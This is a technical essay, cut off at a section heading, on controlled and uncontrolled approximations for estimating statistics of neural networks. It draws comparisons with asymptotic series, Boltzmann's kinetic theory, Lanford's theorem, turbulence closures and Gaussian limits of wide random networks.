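# Controlled and uncontrolled approximations in estimating neural network behaviour

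## What makes an approximation controlled

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. People who build or deploy one often want a statistic of its behaviour, such as its average output over some population of inputs or the chance of a harmful output. The standard method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. The alternative is to calculate the statistic from the weights without running the network. People usually can't do this calculation exactly for a network of realistic size, so they have to approximate, and they want to know how wrong the result can be.

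Physicists call an approximation controlled when they know that its error vanishes as some stated quantity, the small parameter, goes to zero. Ideally, they can also bound the error. If nobody knows of such a parameter or bound, the approximation is uncontrolled. The term describes what people know about the error, so an uncontrolled approximation can still be excellent.

Sampling is a useful standard of comparison because its error is well understood. After $N$ independent runs, the typical error is the spread of the outputs divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so 10,000 runs reduce it to a hundredth of the spread, regardless of the network's internal structure. Sampling is inefficient for rare events. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, estimating that chance to within 10 percent takes about a hundred million runs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently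 than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives rare events as one reason to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead.

The plainest kind of network, and the one they study, is the multilayer perceptron. It takes a list of $n$ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry, and does this $L$ times before a last matrix multiplication:

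$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big)\cdots\big)$$

The width $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers. A common choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The experiments by Wu and colleagues include networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, which have 327,680 weights each. A random network is an untrained one, whose weights are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Wu and colleagues use a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $2/n$, which keeps the typical size of the signal steady from layer to layer.

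### Four grades of control

The word "controlled" has a broad meaning, so it helps to divide its uses by how much we can conclude about the error.

1. No small parameter. Someone replaces a hard quantity with an easier one because the swap seems reasonable, and nobody can name a number whose shrinking would make the two agree.
2. A limit theorem with no rate. A proof establishes that the error goes to zero as, for instance, the width grows, but not how fast. An error of $1/\ln\ln n$ would satisfy such a theorem. It equals 0.45 at a width of 10,000 and is still 0.18 at a width of $10^{100}$.
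3. A rate with unknown constants. The error is at most $C/n$ for some fixed $C$, and nobody has worked out $C$.
4. An explicit bound, with every constant filled in, that a person can compute for the system at hand.

By the definition above, everything except the bare guess is controlled, but only the explicit bound gives a maximum error for a particular network.

Most theorems in this area give a rate with unknown constants, and the notation makes that easy to miss. When a mathematician writes that an error is $O(\varepsilon)$, the claim is that some constant $C$ exists with the error below $C|\varepsilon|$, as Goodman (2008), in *Approximations and perturbations*, spells out in his lecture notes on finance. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues has this form. For a fixed depth and polynomial $\phi$, their procedure reaches a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ as the width goes to infinity.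 It would be a mistake to read off from this what happens at width 256. They do report errors at that width, but those are measurements, and their default network there uses ReLU, which is not a polynomial and so falls outside the theorem. (They believe the proof extends to it with more work.)

Goodman also points out that the constant may depend on something else, such as the time $T$ over which one wants a prediction. It can be finite for every $T$ and still grow without limit as $T$ grows, so that an approximation that works well for a month is worthless for a decade. He calls such approximations, which are not uniform in $T$, the nightmares of every asymptotician. In a neural network, the depth $L$ can play the same role as $T$. A theorem that treats $L$ as fixed leaves open how quickly the constant gets worse as layers are added.

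In *Theories Without Models*, the philosophers of physics Antoniou and Thébault (2024) call an idealisation controlled when current science has the resources to explain why its effect is negligible to the required degree. They call it uncontrolled when those resources are missing but the gap looks like a practical one, and uncontrollable when there is good reason to think the resources will never be available. A limit theorem with no convergence rate does not meet their standard for control, because it gives no reason to think the error is small enough in any actual case.

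### A series that improves and then falls apart

One small integral shows most of what can go right and wrong. Take $x$ from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, variance one) and consider

$$I(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-gx^4}\big]$$

for a small positive $g$. At $g=0$ the answer is 1. To correct it, expand the exponential as $1 - gx^4 + g^2x^8/2 - \dots$ and average each term. The average of $x^{4k}$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $4k-1$, which gives 3, then 105, then 10,395, so

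$$I(g) \approx 1 - 3g + \tfrac{105}{2}g^2 - \tfrac{10395}{6}g^3 + \cdots$$

Numerical integration puts the true value at $g = 0.01$ at 0.97405. The series does this:

| Last term kept ($k$) | Size of that term | Sum so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97000 | −0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.00525 | 0.97525 | +0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.00084 | 0.97436 | +0.00031 |
| 6 | 0.00044 | 0.97426 | +0.00021 |
| 7 | 0.00042 | 0.97383 | −0.00022 |
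| 8 | 0.00048 | 0.97431 | +0.00026 |
| 10 | 0.00088 | 0.97458 | +0.00053 |
| 15 | 0.022 | 0.958 | −0.016 |
| 20 | 3.28 | 3.45 | +2.48 |

The terms shrink until the seventh and then grow, and by the twentieth the sum has reached 3.45 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. With a smaller $g$, the terms start growing later, but they still grow. The integral is infinite for any negative $g$, because $e^{|g|x^4}$ grows faster than the bell curve decays. A power series that converges at some positive $g$ also converges at negative values closer to zero, so this one converges only at zero. The *perturbation theory* page of the encyclopedia nLab gives the same argument for quantum field theories, where a negative coupling makes the system unstable. The argument goes back to a 1952 paper by Freeman Dyson.

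The terms eventually grow because of rare, large values of $x$. The $k$th term averages $x^{4k}$, and most of that average comes from values near $|x| = 2\sqrt{k}$, which is about 5.3 for the seventh term. At $g = 0.01$, $gx^4$ is about 7.8 there, but the expansion assumes it is small. In general, $gx^4$ is about $16gk^2$ near $|x| = 2\sqrt{k}$. The terms $y^k/k!$ of an exponential series grow until $k$ passes $y$, so the averaged terms start growing once $16gk^2$ exceeds $k$, or equivalently once $k$ exceeds $1/(16g)$. For $g = 0.01$ this threshold is 6.25, which agrees with the table.

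Mathematicians call a series like this asymptotic, which means that as $g$ goes to zero, the remainder after any fixed number of terms becomes much smaller than the last term kept (Mariño, 2012, *Lectures on non-perturbative effects in large N gauge theories*). In an actual problem, however, $g$ is fixed, and the definition does not determine what happens as more terms are added.

The usual advice is to stop around the smallest term, which is called optimal truncation. For this same integral, Mariño finds that the remaining error is of order $e^{-1/(16g)}$, up to less important factors (his coupling is four times the $g$ used here). At $g = 0.01$ the exponential is 0.0019, and the actual error is about a tenth of that. Halving $g$ to 0.005 makes the thirteenth term the smallest, at about $6\times10^{-7}$, so the smallest achievable error drops very quickly as $g$ decreases. But at a given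 $g$, adding more terms will not reduce the error any further. Mariño explains that adding any multiple of $e^{-1/(16g)}$ to the function leaves every coefficient of the series unchanged, so the coefficients alone cannot determine the function more precisely than that.

This example has an explicit bound. For positive $y$, the partial sums of the series for $e^{-y}$ alternate above and below the true value, and the error is at most the size of the first omitted term. Both facts still hold after averaging over $x$. So even if we didn't know the true value, we would know that it must lie between the sums through $k=6$ and $k=7$, 0.97383 and 0.97426. Elsewhere, as Goodman says, the idea that the error is about the size of the first neglected term is a rule of thumb with exceptions.

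### Control without accuracy, and accuracy without control

When $g = 0.1$, the bound still holds, and the first three corrections are 0.3, 0.525 and 1.73. The approximation is as controlled as before but nearly useless, because the tightest bounds the series gives on the answer are 0.7 and 1. The actual value is 0.858.

In his notes on perturbation methods, Bretherton reports that they often work well when the parameter is about 0.1 or less, but that this varies greatly from problem to problem and no universal rule exists. Here successive terms grow in proportion to $16g$, so $16g$ has to be small, and at $g = 0.1$ it is 1.6. An unknown constant can hide numerical factors like this 16. Bretherton also insists that smallness only means something for a dimensionless quantity. A length is small only compared with another length, and similarly a width of 256 is large only relative to something.

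An approximation can also be accurate without a small parameter. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) applies a different method to a rescaled version of the same integral. The method starts from an adjustable bell curve instead of expanding around the standard one, and tunes it separately for each value of the coupling. The first approximation is within 5 percent of the exact value, and the second within 3 percent, for every coupling from zero to infinity. However, those percentages come from comparison with the exact integral, which isn't available in problems where someone needs an approximation.

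Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, is a prominent example. Its predictions come from the first few terms of a series in a coupling of about 1/137. Dyson argued, tentatively, that the series diverges, but held that this does not restrict the accuracy of practical calculations. Antoniou and Thébault still count the theory as an uncontrolled, and plausibly uncontrollable, idealisation, because nobody has shown that cutting the series short is justified and there is evidence that the conditions that would justify it fail. Many physicists would object to that label for one of the best-tested theories in science. Some of the disagreement is over how strict the definition of "controlled" should be. Neither side disputes that the predictions match experiment extremely well, or that people trust them for this reason rather than because of a bound on the error.

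### Cumulants, independence and Gaussian closure

Approximations for neural networks mostly concern how neurons vary together. On a random input, every neuron takes a random value, and the next layer combines those values, so its behaviour depends on their joint distribution. That distribution is too large to write down, so people summarise it.

Cumulants are the usual summary. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of a pair is their covariance. Higher orders measure joint variation that means and covariances miss, and they all vanish for a Gaussian. The formal definition goes through averages of products: to get the average of a product, take every way of dividing the factors into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. For two variables this gives

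$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y].$$

Let $X$ be standard normal and $Y = X^2$. $X$ determines $Y$ completely, but their covariance is zero because $X^3$ averages to zero. The dependence appears in the third-order cumulant $\kappa[X,X,Y]$. The average of $X^2Y$ is 3, of which means and covariances account for 1, so the cumulant is 2.

The crudest simplification is to assume that variables do not vary together. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes setting $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ when one knows of no reason for a correlation. Boltzmann's assumption of molecular chaos does the same in the theory of gases, treating the velocities of two molecules about to collide as independent. In a network, suppose one ReLU neuron receives a standard normal signal $z$ and another receives $-z$. Each has a mean of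 about 0.399, so assuming independence gives 0.159 for the average of their product. The true average is 0, because one of the two neurons is always zero. If both neurons receive $z$, the estimate is still 0.159, but the true average is 0.5.

Christiano and colleagues take their main example from number theory. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$, so if "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of twin primes up to $N$. Together, all the corrections that mathematicians know of raise this estimate by about 30 percent, and the corrected formula appears to agree with the data. However, the same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ gives just as many pairs of consecutive primes, and infinitely many in all. Only one such pair exists, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

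They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in an estimate like this, and the distinction carries over to networks. The first is chance. A given stretch of integers may hold a few more or fewer twin primes than expected, and the heuristic predicts how large these fluctuations should be. The estimate is also defeasible, meaning that someone may notice a new connection between the two events and have to replace it. The heuristic's probabilities reflect only the first kind of uncertainty. For example, before anyone considers even numbers, it gives probability 1 to a false statement. In an uncontrolled approximation, the defeasible part of the uncertainty is the part without a bound.

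Gaussian closure is less drastic, because it keeps the covariances. Suppose a layer multiplies two neurons together. The mean of the product depends on their covariance, but its variance depends on a fourth-order quantity. If the next layer multiplies again, its variance depends on eighth-order quantities of the original pair, and the order keeps rising with each such layer, so the equations for the means and covariances never form a closed system. Gaussian closure closes the system by setting every cumulant above the second to zero, as though the neurons were jointly Gaussian.

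This fails, for example, when $X$ is standard normal and $Y = SX$, where $S$ is $+1$ or $-1$ on the toss of a fair coin. $Y$ is also exactly standard normal and has zero covariance with $X$, so Gaussian closure treats them as independent and gives $XY$ a variance of 1. But $XY$ equals $SX^2$, whose variance is 3. Checking the distribution of each variable and their correlation would not reveal the error.

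Neither step has a small parameter by default, but either can be given one. The error from presuming that two quantities are independent is exactly their covariance, so a proof that the covariance is small makes the approximation controlled. For the signals entering two different neurons in a wide random network, Wu and colleagues give the typical covariance as $O(1/\sqrt{n})$. The covariance is small because the weights are random and $n$ is large, so anyone applying the approximation to another kind of network has to establish separately that the covariance is small there.

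Another way to seek control is to keep third-order cumulants, then fourth-order ones, until the answer stops changing, but this may not work. It relies on a parameter of the method, the cutoff order, instead of a parameter of the problem such as $n$ or $g$. In the quartic integral, extra orders at fixed $g$ eventually ruin the answer. In quantum physics, according to *Many-Body Open Quantum Systems* (2024), calculations with cumulant expansions have generally not converged, because the computation required grows too fast with the order or because the error falls slowly or unevenly. Some other expansions, such as matrix-product states, often do converge.

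### Averages over weights and averages over inputs

A network's output depends on its weights and its input, and one can average over either. The average over weights, which physicists call annealed, describes what many random networks would produce on one fixed input. The average over inputs, which they call quenched, describes what one fixed network produces on many random inputs. A person worried about a particular network wants the quenched average, but much of deep learning theory is about the annealed one, including the result that the outputs of wide random networks at a fixed input are close to Gaussian.

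The gap between them can be large, even in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and the initialisation described earlier. The output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so at any fixed input the average output over weights is exactly zero at every width. If we instead fix the weights and average one output over standard normal inputs, each hidden neuron has a positive mean of about 0.56, and the output sums these means, weighted by that network's output weights. The result varies between networks with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Using the exact annealed answer, zero, as an estimate for one network would typically give an error of about 0.8, when the output itself has a typical size of only 1.4. In this shallow case, we can compute the correct average exactly from the weights by multiplying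 each output weight by the length of the corresponding neuron's weight vector, adding up the products, and dividing by $\sqrt{2\pi}$.

For other quantities the two averages nearly coincide. In the same network, the hidden layer's mean squared activation, averaged over inputs, varies between networks around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/n$, or about 0.0055 at width 256. An annealed calculation is therefore accurate for almost any single network. Physicists call such quantities self-averaging. Showing that a quantity is self-averaging requires a separate argument about how much networks differ from one another, which a theorem about the average over weights does not provide. Nor can one network's average over inputs be used to determine how other networks would respond to a given input.

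### Four questions to put to a claim of control

To judge whether an approximation is controlled, we first need to know which parameter has to be small and how small it is in the network at hand, including numerical factors. If the parameter is $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, it matters whether the error is about $1/n$ or $100/n$, and whether the constant depends on depth.

A result's scope also depends on which networks it covers and which average it uses. A result is restricted if it assumes random weights, polynomial activations or Gaussian inputs, or if it holds only on average over the weights.

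Whether an approximation is controlled also depends on how error is measured. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has an absolute error of a millionth but a relative error of 100 percent, and for a harmful output the relative error usually matters more. Wu and colleagues bound the mean squared error over random networks. This allows a few networks to have much larger errors than the rest, but at most one network in a hundred can have an error more than ten times the root mean square.

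Finally, approximations differ in whether readers can tell when they are used outside the range where they apply. For the quartic series, the certified interval widens as $g$ grows, so anybody can see that it has stopped being informative. The presumption of independence provides no such warning, and its answer for consecutive primes looks just as plausible as its answer for twin primes.

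## Independence assumptions in the theory of gases and turbulence

Physicists made independence assumptions about gases and turbulence long before anyone trained a neural network, and we now know how both turned out. Mathematicians eventually proved that the assumption about gases holds in a stated limit. The similar-looking assumption about turbulence led to predictions of flows with negative energy, which is impossible.

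### Molecular chaos and Loschmidt's objection

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, so nobody can calculate their joint behaviour. Ludwig Boltzmann's 1872 equation describes the gas using only a density $f(t,x,v)$, the share of molecules at position $x$ with velocity $v$ at time $t$. Collisions change this density, and their rate depends on how often two molecules with given velocities meet, which requires a density for pairs, $f_2$. The equation for $f_2$ involves triples, the equation for triples involves groups of four, and so on.

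Boltzmann closed the system by assuming molecular chaos: for two molecules about to collide, $f_2$ is the product of their separate densities. The result is an equation for $f$ alone:

$$\partial_t f + v\cdot\nabla_x f = \iint \big(f' f'_* - f f_*\big)\,\big((v-v_*)\cdot\omega\big)_+\,dv_*\,d\omega$$

The left side describes molecules moving freely in straight lines. On the right, $f f_*$ accounts for collisions that knock molecules out of velocity $v$, and $f'f'_*$ for collisions that bring them into it. The last factor is the speed at which the two molecules approach each other along $\omega$, the line between their centres.

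Boltzmann also derived the arrow of time from this equation. The rate of increase of the entropy, $-\int f\ln f$, is a weighted average of $(a-b)(\ln a-\ln b)$, where $a=f'f'_*$ and $b=ff_*$. The two factors never have opposite signs, so entropy never falls. The argument requires the pair densities to be products of single-particle densities, because otherwise the logarithms would not match the terms they multiply.

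Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If every velocity is reversed in a gas whose entropy has been rising for a minute, the molecules retrace their paths and the entropy falls for the next minute. Boltzmann's equation is therefore wrong about the reversed gas, and the error must come from the independence assumption, since everything else in the derivation is ordinary mechanics. In the reversed gas, the molecules about to collide are the ones that had just collided before the reversal, so their velocities are correlated.

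The assumption of molecular chaos is asymmetric in time because it applies the product rule only to molecules that are about to collide. If Boltzmann had applied the rule to molecules that had just collided, the collision term would have had the opposite sign, and his equation would have predicted falling entropy. *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020) stresses that modern derivations still have to apply the rule to incoming rather than outgoing pairs, so molecular chaos involves more than statistical independence.

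### Lanford's theorem

Assuming that molecules start out independent is reasonable, since it only concerns how the gas was prepared. But collisions create correlations, and Boltzmann needed the molecules to be independent at every later moment too. *A brief introduction to the scaling limits and effective equations* (2020) argues that this persistence of independence, which mathematicians call propagation of chaos, should be proved rather than assumed.

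Harold Grad found the limit in which to look for one. In this limit, a three-dimensional gas consists of $N$ hard spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks while $N\varepsilon^2$ stays fixed. Halving the diameter then quadruples the number of spheres and halves the total volume they fill, but a typical sphere still travels the same distance between collisions. With that distance as the unit of length, $\varepsilon$ is a small dimensionless parameter, roughly 1/200 for air at atmospheric pressure.

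In 1975, Oscar Lanford proved that in this limit the density of the spheres converges to the solution of Boltzmann's equation, and that groups of spheres remain independent. The proof depends on recollisions being rare. Two spheres can be correlated when they meet only if they have hit each other before or have both been involved in the same chain of collisions. In a sparse gas, a sphere that has just bounced off another has to leave at almost exactly the right angle to meet it again. According to *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the total difference between $f_2$ and the product is of order $\varepsilon^2$ in three dimensions for short times, so the covariance that the presumption of independence ignores has a proven size.

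Lanford's theorem resolves Loschmidt's objection while allowing that the reversed gas exists. As *Probability as typicality* explains, the theorem describes the vast majority of microscopic states compatible with the initial density, not just their average, so the density is self-averaging in the sense of the previous section. The reversed gas is one of the exceptions. *One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit* (2016) traces the asymmetry in time to the joint densities of several spheres, which fail to converge on certain very small sets of configurations. Those sets are different when time runs the other way, and the information needed to retrace the motion disappears with them in the limit.

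However, the theorem holds for only about a fifth of the average time between one molecule's collisions, a figure that *Validité de la théorie cinétique des gaz* (2023) takes from Lanford's work. For air, that is a fraction of a billionth of a second, and most molecules have not collided by then. The time is still long enough for the entropy to change measurably, as *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation* (2016) notes, so the theorem did show that reversible mechanics can produce an irreversible equation.

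The restriction came from the method of proof. Lanford wrote the density as a series over possible collision histories and bounded the terms without using the cancellation between molecules entering and leaving a given velocity. Bodineau and colleagues say that, with some exaggeration, this amounts to solving $df/dt=f^2$. Starting from $f=1$, the solution is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$. But a series can stop converging even when the quantity it represents stays finite. If the sign is changed to $df/dt=-f^2$, the solution is $1/(1+t)$, which is finite at all later times, but its power series $1-t+t^2-\dots$ converges only for $t<1$.

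### Extending the proof to long times

For almost fifty years nobody removed the restriction except in special cases, such as a thin cloud expanding into a vacuum. In 2023, *Validité de la théorie cinétique des gaz* still described the general extension as open and perhaps impossible with existing methods. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) then announced a proof that works for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a sufficiently regular solution.

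They divide the time into many short steps. At each step they split the joint density into a product part and a part that comes from correlations. They compare the product part directly with Boltzmann's solution, which they assume to be well behaved, and expand only the correlations back through earlier steps, because expanding the whole density at once would produce a divergent series.

It remains to show that the correlations stay small, even though the number of possible collision histories is enormous. Represent each history as a graph whose nodes are collisions, so that a recollision closes a cycle. There are at most $C^m m^{\rho}$ graphs with $m$ nodes and $\rho$ cycles. Choosing a short enough time step compensates for the factor $C^m$. For the rest, Deng and colleagues limit $m$ to a power of $|\ln\varepsilon|$ and show that every cycle contributes, on average, a small factor $\varepsilon^{\gamma}$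 for some $\gamma>0$. The total is then roughly

$$\big(|\ln\varepsilon|^{C'}\,\varepsilon^{\gamma}\big)^{\rho},$$

which goes to zero because any power of $\varepsilon$ eventually beats any power of its logarithm. Most of the work lies in proving the gain per cycle, because cycles can be entangled so that closing one forces others to close. The paper cuts each graph into small pieces in a carefully chosen order to find enough independent constraints.

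For groups of up to $|\ln\varepsilon|$ spheres, the final bound limits the total difference between the joint density and the product of Boltzmann densities to $\varepsilon^{\theta}$. No unknown constant multiplies $\varepsilon^{\theta}$, but the bound holds only when $\varepsilon$ is below an unspecified threshold that depends on the time span and the solution. The result is therefore still a rate with unknown constants, the third of the four grades described earlier.

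The bound also depends on the exponent $\theta$, which the theorem requires only to be positive and determined by the dimension. One of the exponents in the proof contains the term $3^{-(d+2)}$, which is 1/243 in three dimensions. If $\theta$ were that small, the bound for air would be about 0.98, on a scale where two densities with no overlap differ by 2. Deng and colleagues expect that refining the proof would bring $\theta$ close to 1 for single spheres, which would give a bound of about 0.005. When a regular solution exists forever, they can also let the time span grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only as slowly as $\ln|\ln\varepsilon|$.

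The theorem also requires the spheres to start out independent, except that they cannot overlap, with a smooth density that falls off quickly at high speeds. Boltzmann's equation must have a regular solution throughout. Mathematicians have proved this for long times only in particular settings, such as gases close to equilibrium. The result does not extend to forces with unlimited range, for which Bodineau and colleagues consider the problem fully open.

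In a sequel, *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), Deng, Hani and Ma derive the equations of fluid motion from Boltzmann's equation. This step requires Boltzmann's equation to hold over long times, because it takes the collision rate to infinity. They again assume very regular solutions, which excludes shock waves, and their derivation applies to a rarefied gas, not a liquid like water.

The 2024 paper runs to about 190 pages. Bodineau and colleagues, specialists who had extended Lanford's theorem in other directions, present its result as an established theorem and a crucial advance. That is a strong endorsement, but their article explains the key ideas and is not a line-by-line verification of the proof.

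### The quasi-normal closure and negative energy

A turbulent fluid presents the same problem of equations that never close. Let $u$ stand for the velocity, which varies randomly from place to place. The equation of motion contains a term quadratic in $u$ and a friction term with viscosity $\nu$. Leaving out coefficients and positions, the averages obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle uu\rangle = \langle uuu\rangle - 2\nu\langle uu\rangle, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\langle uuu\rangle = \langle uuuu\rangle - 3\nu\langle uuu\rangle,$$

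and so on. The second-order average gives the energy in eddies of each size, and the third-order average gives the rate at which energy passes between sizes.

The quasi-normal closure, which dates to Mikhail Millionshchikov in 1941, sets the fourth-order cumulant to zero. For a velocity with mean zero, this replaces $\langle uuuu\rangle$ with a sum of products $\langle uu\rangle\langle uu\rangle$, so the two equations suffice. It is a milder assumption than full Gaussian closure, which would also set the third-order average to zero and stop all energy transfer between eddies. *Optimal thermalization in a shell model of homogeneous turbulence* (2015) calls the quasi-normal closure an inconsistent use of Gaussianity, because it treats the flow as Gaussian at fourth order but not at third. Still, the assumption had some appeal, because measured velocities at a single point in a turbulent flow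 are close to Gaussian.

In 1963, Yoshimitsu Ogura computed with the closure and found that the energy became negative for some of the large eddies that hold most of it. Energy is an average of squared velocities and cannot be negative, so no flow could have the statistics that the closure predicted. *Turbulence and turbulent pattern formation in a minimal model for active fluids* (2017) attributes the failure to the missing cumulants, without which the equations overestimate the transfer of energy.

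A caricature with two variables shows how this happens. Let $E$ be the energy of the large eddies and $T$ the rate at which they lose it, ignore viscosity, and let products of second-order averages drive $T$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-T,\qquad \frac{dT}{dt}=E^2.$$

With initial values $E=1$ and $T=0$, $T$ keeps growing while the energy $E$ falls, because nothing in these equations reduces $T$. The energy reaches zero at $t\approx1.72$, when $T$ is about 0.82, and then becomes negative.

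### What damping repaired

In a real flow, the motion of the other eddies scrambles the correlations behind $T$, an effect partly represented by the discarded cumulant. Around 1970, Steven Orszag restored this effect by replacing the missing cumulant with an assumed damping term, $-\mu\langle uuu\rangle$. In the caricature, the second equation becomes $dT/dt=E^2-\mu T$, but for small $\mu$ the energy still becomes negative. The Markov approximation prevents this by also assuming that $T$ adjusts immediately to its equilibrium value $E^2/\mu$. The energy then follows $dE/dt=-E^2/\mu$, whose solution $1/(1+t/\mu)$ stays positive.

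The full version is the eddy-damped quasi-normal Markovian closure, which researchers still use. *Two-point Turbulence Closures in Physical Space* (2025) adopts Orszag's ideas because they are simple and reproduce the observed way in which energy decreases with eddy size. But the closure has no small parameter, and its damping rate is a modelling choice. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, which applies the closure to a simplified model of turbulence, recommends adjusting the rate until the energies match a simulation of the full equations as closely as possible, so agreement with those energies is partly built in. *Optimal thermalization in a shell model of homogeneous turbulence* also cites counterexamples in two or fewer dimensions where negative energies return despite the repair.

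Even where the closure predicts the energies correctly, it misses intermittency, the tendency of turbulence to concentrate its activity in rare, violent bursts. According to the review *Cascades and transitions in turbulent flows* (2018), the closure cannot produce intermittency because it assumes that the statistics are nearly Gaussian. The damping was designed to correct second-order averages and does little to help estimate the probability of an extreme event.

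A molecule in a sparse gas almost always collides with a molecule it has not interacted with before, whereas eddies in a turbulent fluid keep interacting strongly with the same neighbours, so correlations accumulate and affect later interactions. When waves interact weakly, the strength of their interactions can serve as a small parameter. Deng and Hani derived a counterpart of Boltzmann's equation for such waves before they turned to gases.

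### Controllable and uncontrollable idealisations

The philosopher Lawrence Sklar calls an idealisation controllable if we can use theory to compensate for what it leaves out, and uncontrollable otherwise. Dilution is controllable in this sense, at least within the range of the theorems, because one can estimate the correlations at a given $\varepsilon$ and add them back. Nobody has a comparable procedure for deriving the next correction to eddy damping from the fluid equations and bounding the remaining error.

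It is risky to conclude that an idealisation can't be controlled because every attempt to control it has failed. Boltzmann's assumption had no proof for a century. The first proof covered only a fifth of a collision time. A proof for much longer times came a year after specialists wondered in print whether the existing methods could ever go further. Boltzmann's equation had made good predictions throughout, and the proofs changed only what people could say about its error.

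Antoniou and Thébault discuss a possible middle category of uncontrolled idealisations that scientists have good theoretical reasons to find plausible. They add that this category would need a robust way to distinguish such idealisations from arbitrary simplifications. The quasi-normal closure shows how hard it would be to tell them apart, because it had a plausible motivation and a clean derivation, yet a calculation with it produced a number that no flow could have. Closures for neural networks can be checked in the same way, since a negative variance or a probability above 1 would reveal a bad one. But the damped closure passes this test for ordinary three-dimensional turbulence and still leaves out the bursts.

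## Wide random networks and central limit theorems with error bounds

A wide random network is the closest neural-network counterpart of Boltzmann's dilute gas. Its small parameter is $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. Mathematicians have proved that as $n$ grows, the output at a fixed input becomes Gaussian over the random draw of the weights, and since 2023 they have known the exact rate of convergence for a single input.

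### Why the output is nearly Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer, fix the input, and draw the weights at random. The output is

$$F=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\phi(z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the signal entering hidden neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is that neuron's output weight. Each neuron has its own weights, so the $n$ terms are independent. They also have the same distribution, with mean zero and a variance proportional to $1/n$. By the ordinary central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows.

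Radford Neal made this argument in the 1990s. It applies to several inputs at once, so the outputs at any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Here its mean is zero, so the covariance between the outputs at each pair of inputs determines it.

With a second hidden layer, the terms of the sum stop being independent, because every neuron in the second layer receives signals from the same first layer. The way around this is to freeze the first $\ell$ layers and draw only the next set of weights. Each signal in the next layer is then a fixed combination of fresh Gaussian weights, so the signals are exactly Gaussian and independent of one another. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, each neuron's signals have covariance

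$$\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\big)\,\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x')\big).$$

This covariance is itself random, because it depends on the frozen layers. But it is an average over $n$ neurons, so it varies less and less between networks as the width grows. In the limit it settles at a fixed value, which we can calculate one layer at a time:

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big],$$

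where $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian with the covariances that $K^{(\ell)}$ gives for the two inputs. The recursion starts from the first layer's covariance, which is proportional to the dot product of $x$ and $x'$. However wide the network, each step needs only an average over two Gaussian variables.

*Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) credits two 2018 papers with heuristic arguments and experiments for deep networks, and Boris Hanin with a rigorous limit theorem in 2023. A limit theorem of this kind gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show whether a width of 1,000 is large enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

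### The exact error in one hidden layer

For one hidden ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and no biases (constants added to the signals), we can calculate one measure of the error exactly. Scale the input so that each $z_j$ is standard normal. If we freeze the hidden layer, the output is exactly Gaussian with variance

$$A=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(z_j)^2.$$

The distribution of the output over all the weights is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and it departs from a Gaussian only because $A$ varies between networks.

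A ReLU sets half of the values of $z_j$ to zero, which halves the averages of $z_j^2$ and $z_j^4$. Thus $\phi(z_j)^2$ has mean $1/2$ and $\phi(z_j)^4$ has mean $3/2$, and the variance of $\phi(z_j)^2$ is $3/2-1/4=5/4$. Adding up $n$ independent terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A]=1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(A)=\frac{4}{n^2}\cdot n\cdot\frac54=\frac5n.$$

A Gaussian with variance $A$ has a fourth moment of $3A^2$, so

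$$\mathbb{E}[F^4]=3\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]=3\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)=3+\frac{15}{n}.$$

The excess kurtosis of a distribution with mean zero is the ratio of its fourth moment to its squared variance, minus 3, which is the value of that ratio for a Gaussian. Here the excess kurtosis is exactly $15/n$ at every width, which gives 0.059 at $n=256$ and 0.015 at $n=1{,}000$. Rescaling the input doesn't change it, because the scale cancels in the ratio.

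### Turning the limit into a bound

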